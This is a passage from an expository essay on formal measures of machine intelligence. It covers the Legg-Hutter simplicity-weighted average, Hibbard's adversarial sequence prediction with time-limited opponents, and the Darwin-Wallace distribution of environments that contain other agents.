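The formula averages over environments, so an agent can score well even if it fails in a hostile one. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will have settled on "Yes", but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew, and that a test should reward such reasoning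 on average "even if in some cases this leads to failure".

An opponent built to defeat one particular agent has almost no influence on a simplicity-weighted average. The simplest general way to build one is to run a copy of the agent and do whatever makes its next action fail, which takes a program slightly longer than the agent's own. If the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and no shorter program can defeat it, losing every game to that opponent lowers its score by at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Such tailored attacks affect the average even less when the agent is more complex. A weakness that a simple strategy can exploit, such as KataGo's, would count for more.

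*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) remarks that the weighting may lean too heavily on the simplest tasks. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the weighting can't be computed, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The rewards also include luck, as the disconnected thermostat's bits did, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does.

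*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents in pairs instead of adding up their rewards from different environments. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more there. This method needs only a ranking of the agents within each environment, but it replaces the weights on environments with a rule about which groups of environments outvote the rest.

### Contests with a limited opponent

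Taking an agent's minimum score over all environments would account for every attack tailored to it, but every agent would score zero because some environments give no reward to any agent. Excluding those environments doesn't help much. For example, a player might open one of two doors once, with the prize behind the left door in one game and behind the right door in another. Both games can be won, but an agent that always makes the same choice loses one of them. The highest minimum expected score is one half, which an agent gets by tossing a fair coin.

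Hibbard showed in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that learning doesn't raise the minimum, using a version of matching pennies for computer programs. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1, and the predictor tries to match the evader. Both see all the earlier rounds.

Hibbard proves that the side with enough extra computing time always wins in the end. For any time limit that a program can calculate, he constructs a predictor that eventually matches every evader running within it. In round n, this predictor does the following:

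1. It runs every possible evader program up to length n, stopping each one at the time limit.
2. It discards the programs whose output differs from what the real evader has played so far.
3. It plays the digit that the first remaining program would play next.

A wrong program can mislead the predictor only once, because the predictor then removes it from the list. Only finitely many programs come before the real evader's on the list, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

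Reversing every digit this predictor plays turns it into an evader that eventually beats every predictor within the limit. So each program loses all but finitely many rounds to some opponent with more computing time. Taking the minimum over opponents with unlimited computing time would therefore give every program a long-run winning rate of zero and a fair coin one half, ranking the coin above any possible intelligence.

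In 2011 Hibbard turned the game into a measure by limiting the opponents' computing time. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) restates it. A list of ever faster-growing functions sets the time limits, and level m contains every evader whose running time eventually stays below the m-th limit. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict *all* the evaders, so the score depends on its worst result at each level. The measure has the same form as Flint's question about the largest perturbation a system can absorb, with computing time in place of perturbation size.

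Alexander and Hibbard call the choice of list somewhat arbitrary and show that other ways of measuring growth give other scales. Some of these scales sort predictors into classes without giving each one a number.

They also prove that no program can calculate the scores, or even decide which of two predictors scores higher. For any program M, we can build a predictor that plays 1 until M finishes and then plays like a strong predictor. This predictor scores higher than one that always plays 1 if and only if M eventually finishes. A program that could compare their scores could therefore determine whether M ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do for every M.

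The score also doesn't measure how long learning takes. A predictor that loses its first billion rounds and then wins every one counts as having learned, though it would do worse than the coin in a match of 1,000 rounds.

### Environments that contain other agents

Most agents meet rivals that are neither random sequences nor opponents with a fixed amount of extra computing time. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object that Legg and Hutter's weighting gives almost no probability to environments that contain other agents. They add that very simple programs outperform the smartest human on many simple tasks, so an average that favours simple tasks can rate those programs as more intelligent than the human.

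Their replacement, the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, weights environments by the agents likely to survive in them. It starts with randomly chosen simple environments and simple agents and lets them interact. At each step an agent may die and be replaced by a new one, and agents with lower average rewards are more likely to die. If rewards run from −1 to 1, one of the rules they suggest could give the most successful agent a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step and the least successful an 11 per cent chance. Occasionally a new environment replaces the old one, so agents that depend on one setting lose their advantage. Capable agents become more likely as the number of steps increases.

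The distribution can't be calculated exactly, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose building tests in stages. Testers put a group of agents into a shared environment and replace those with the lowest average rewards with new ones. The survivors become the environment for the next group of candidates. The opponents are then about as able as the agent being tested, and they pursue their own rewards, which may or may not conflict with that agent's.

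A score from such a test depends on who else is in the group, so an agent's score can fall because the others improved. The selection rule also affects which kinds of opponent remain. The ring attacker beat KataGo but loses to amateurs, so its average reward in a varied group of Go players would be low, and the testers would probably remove it early. KataGo would then keep its high score because the one opponent that could lower it would be gone.
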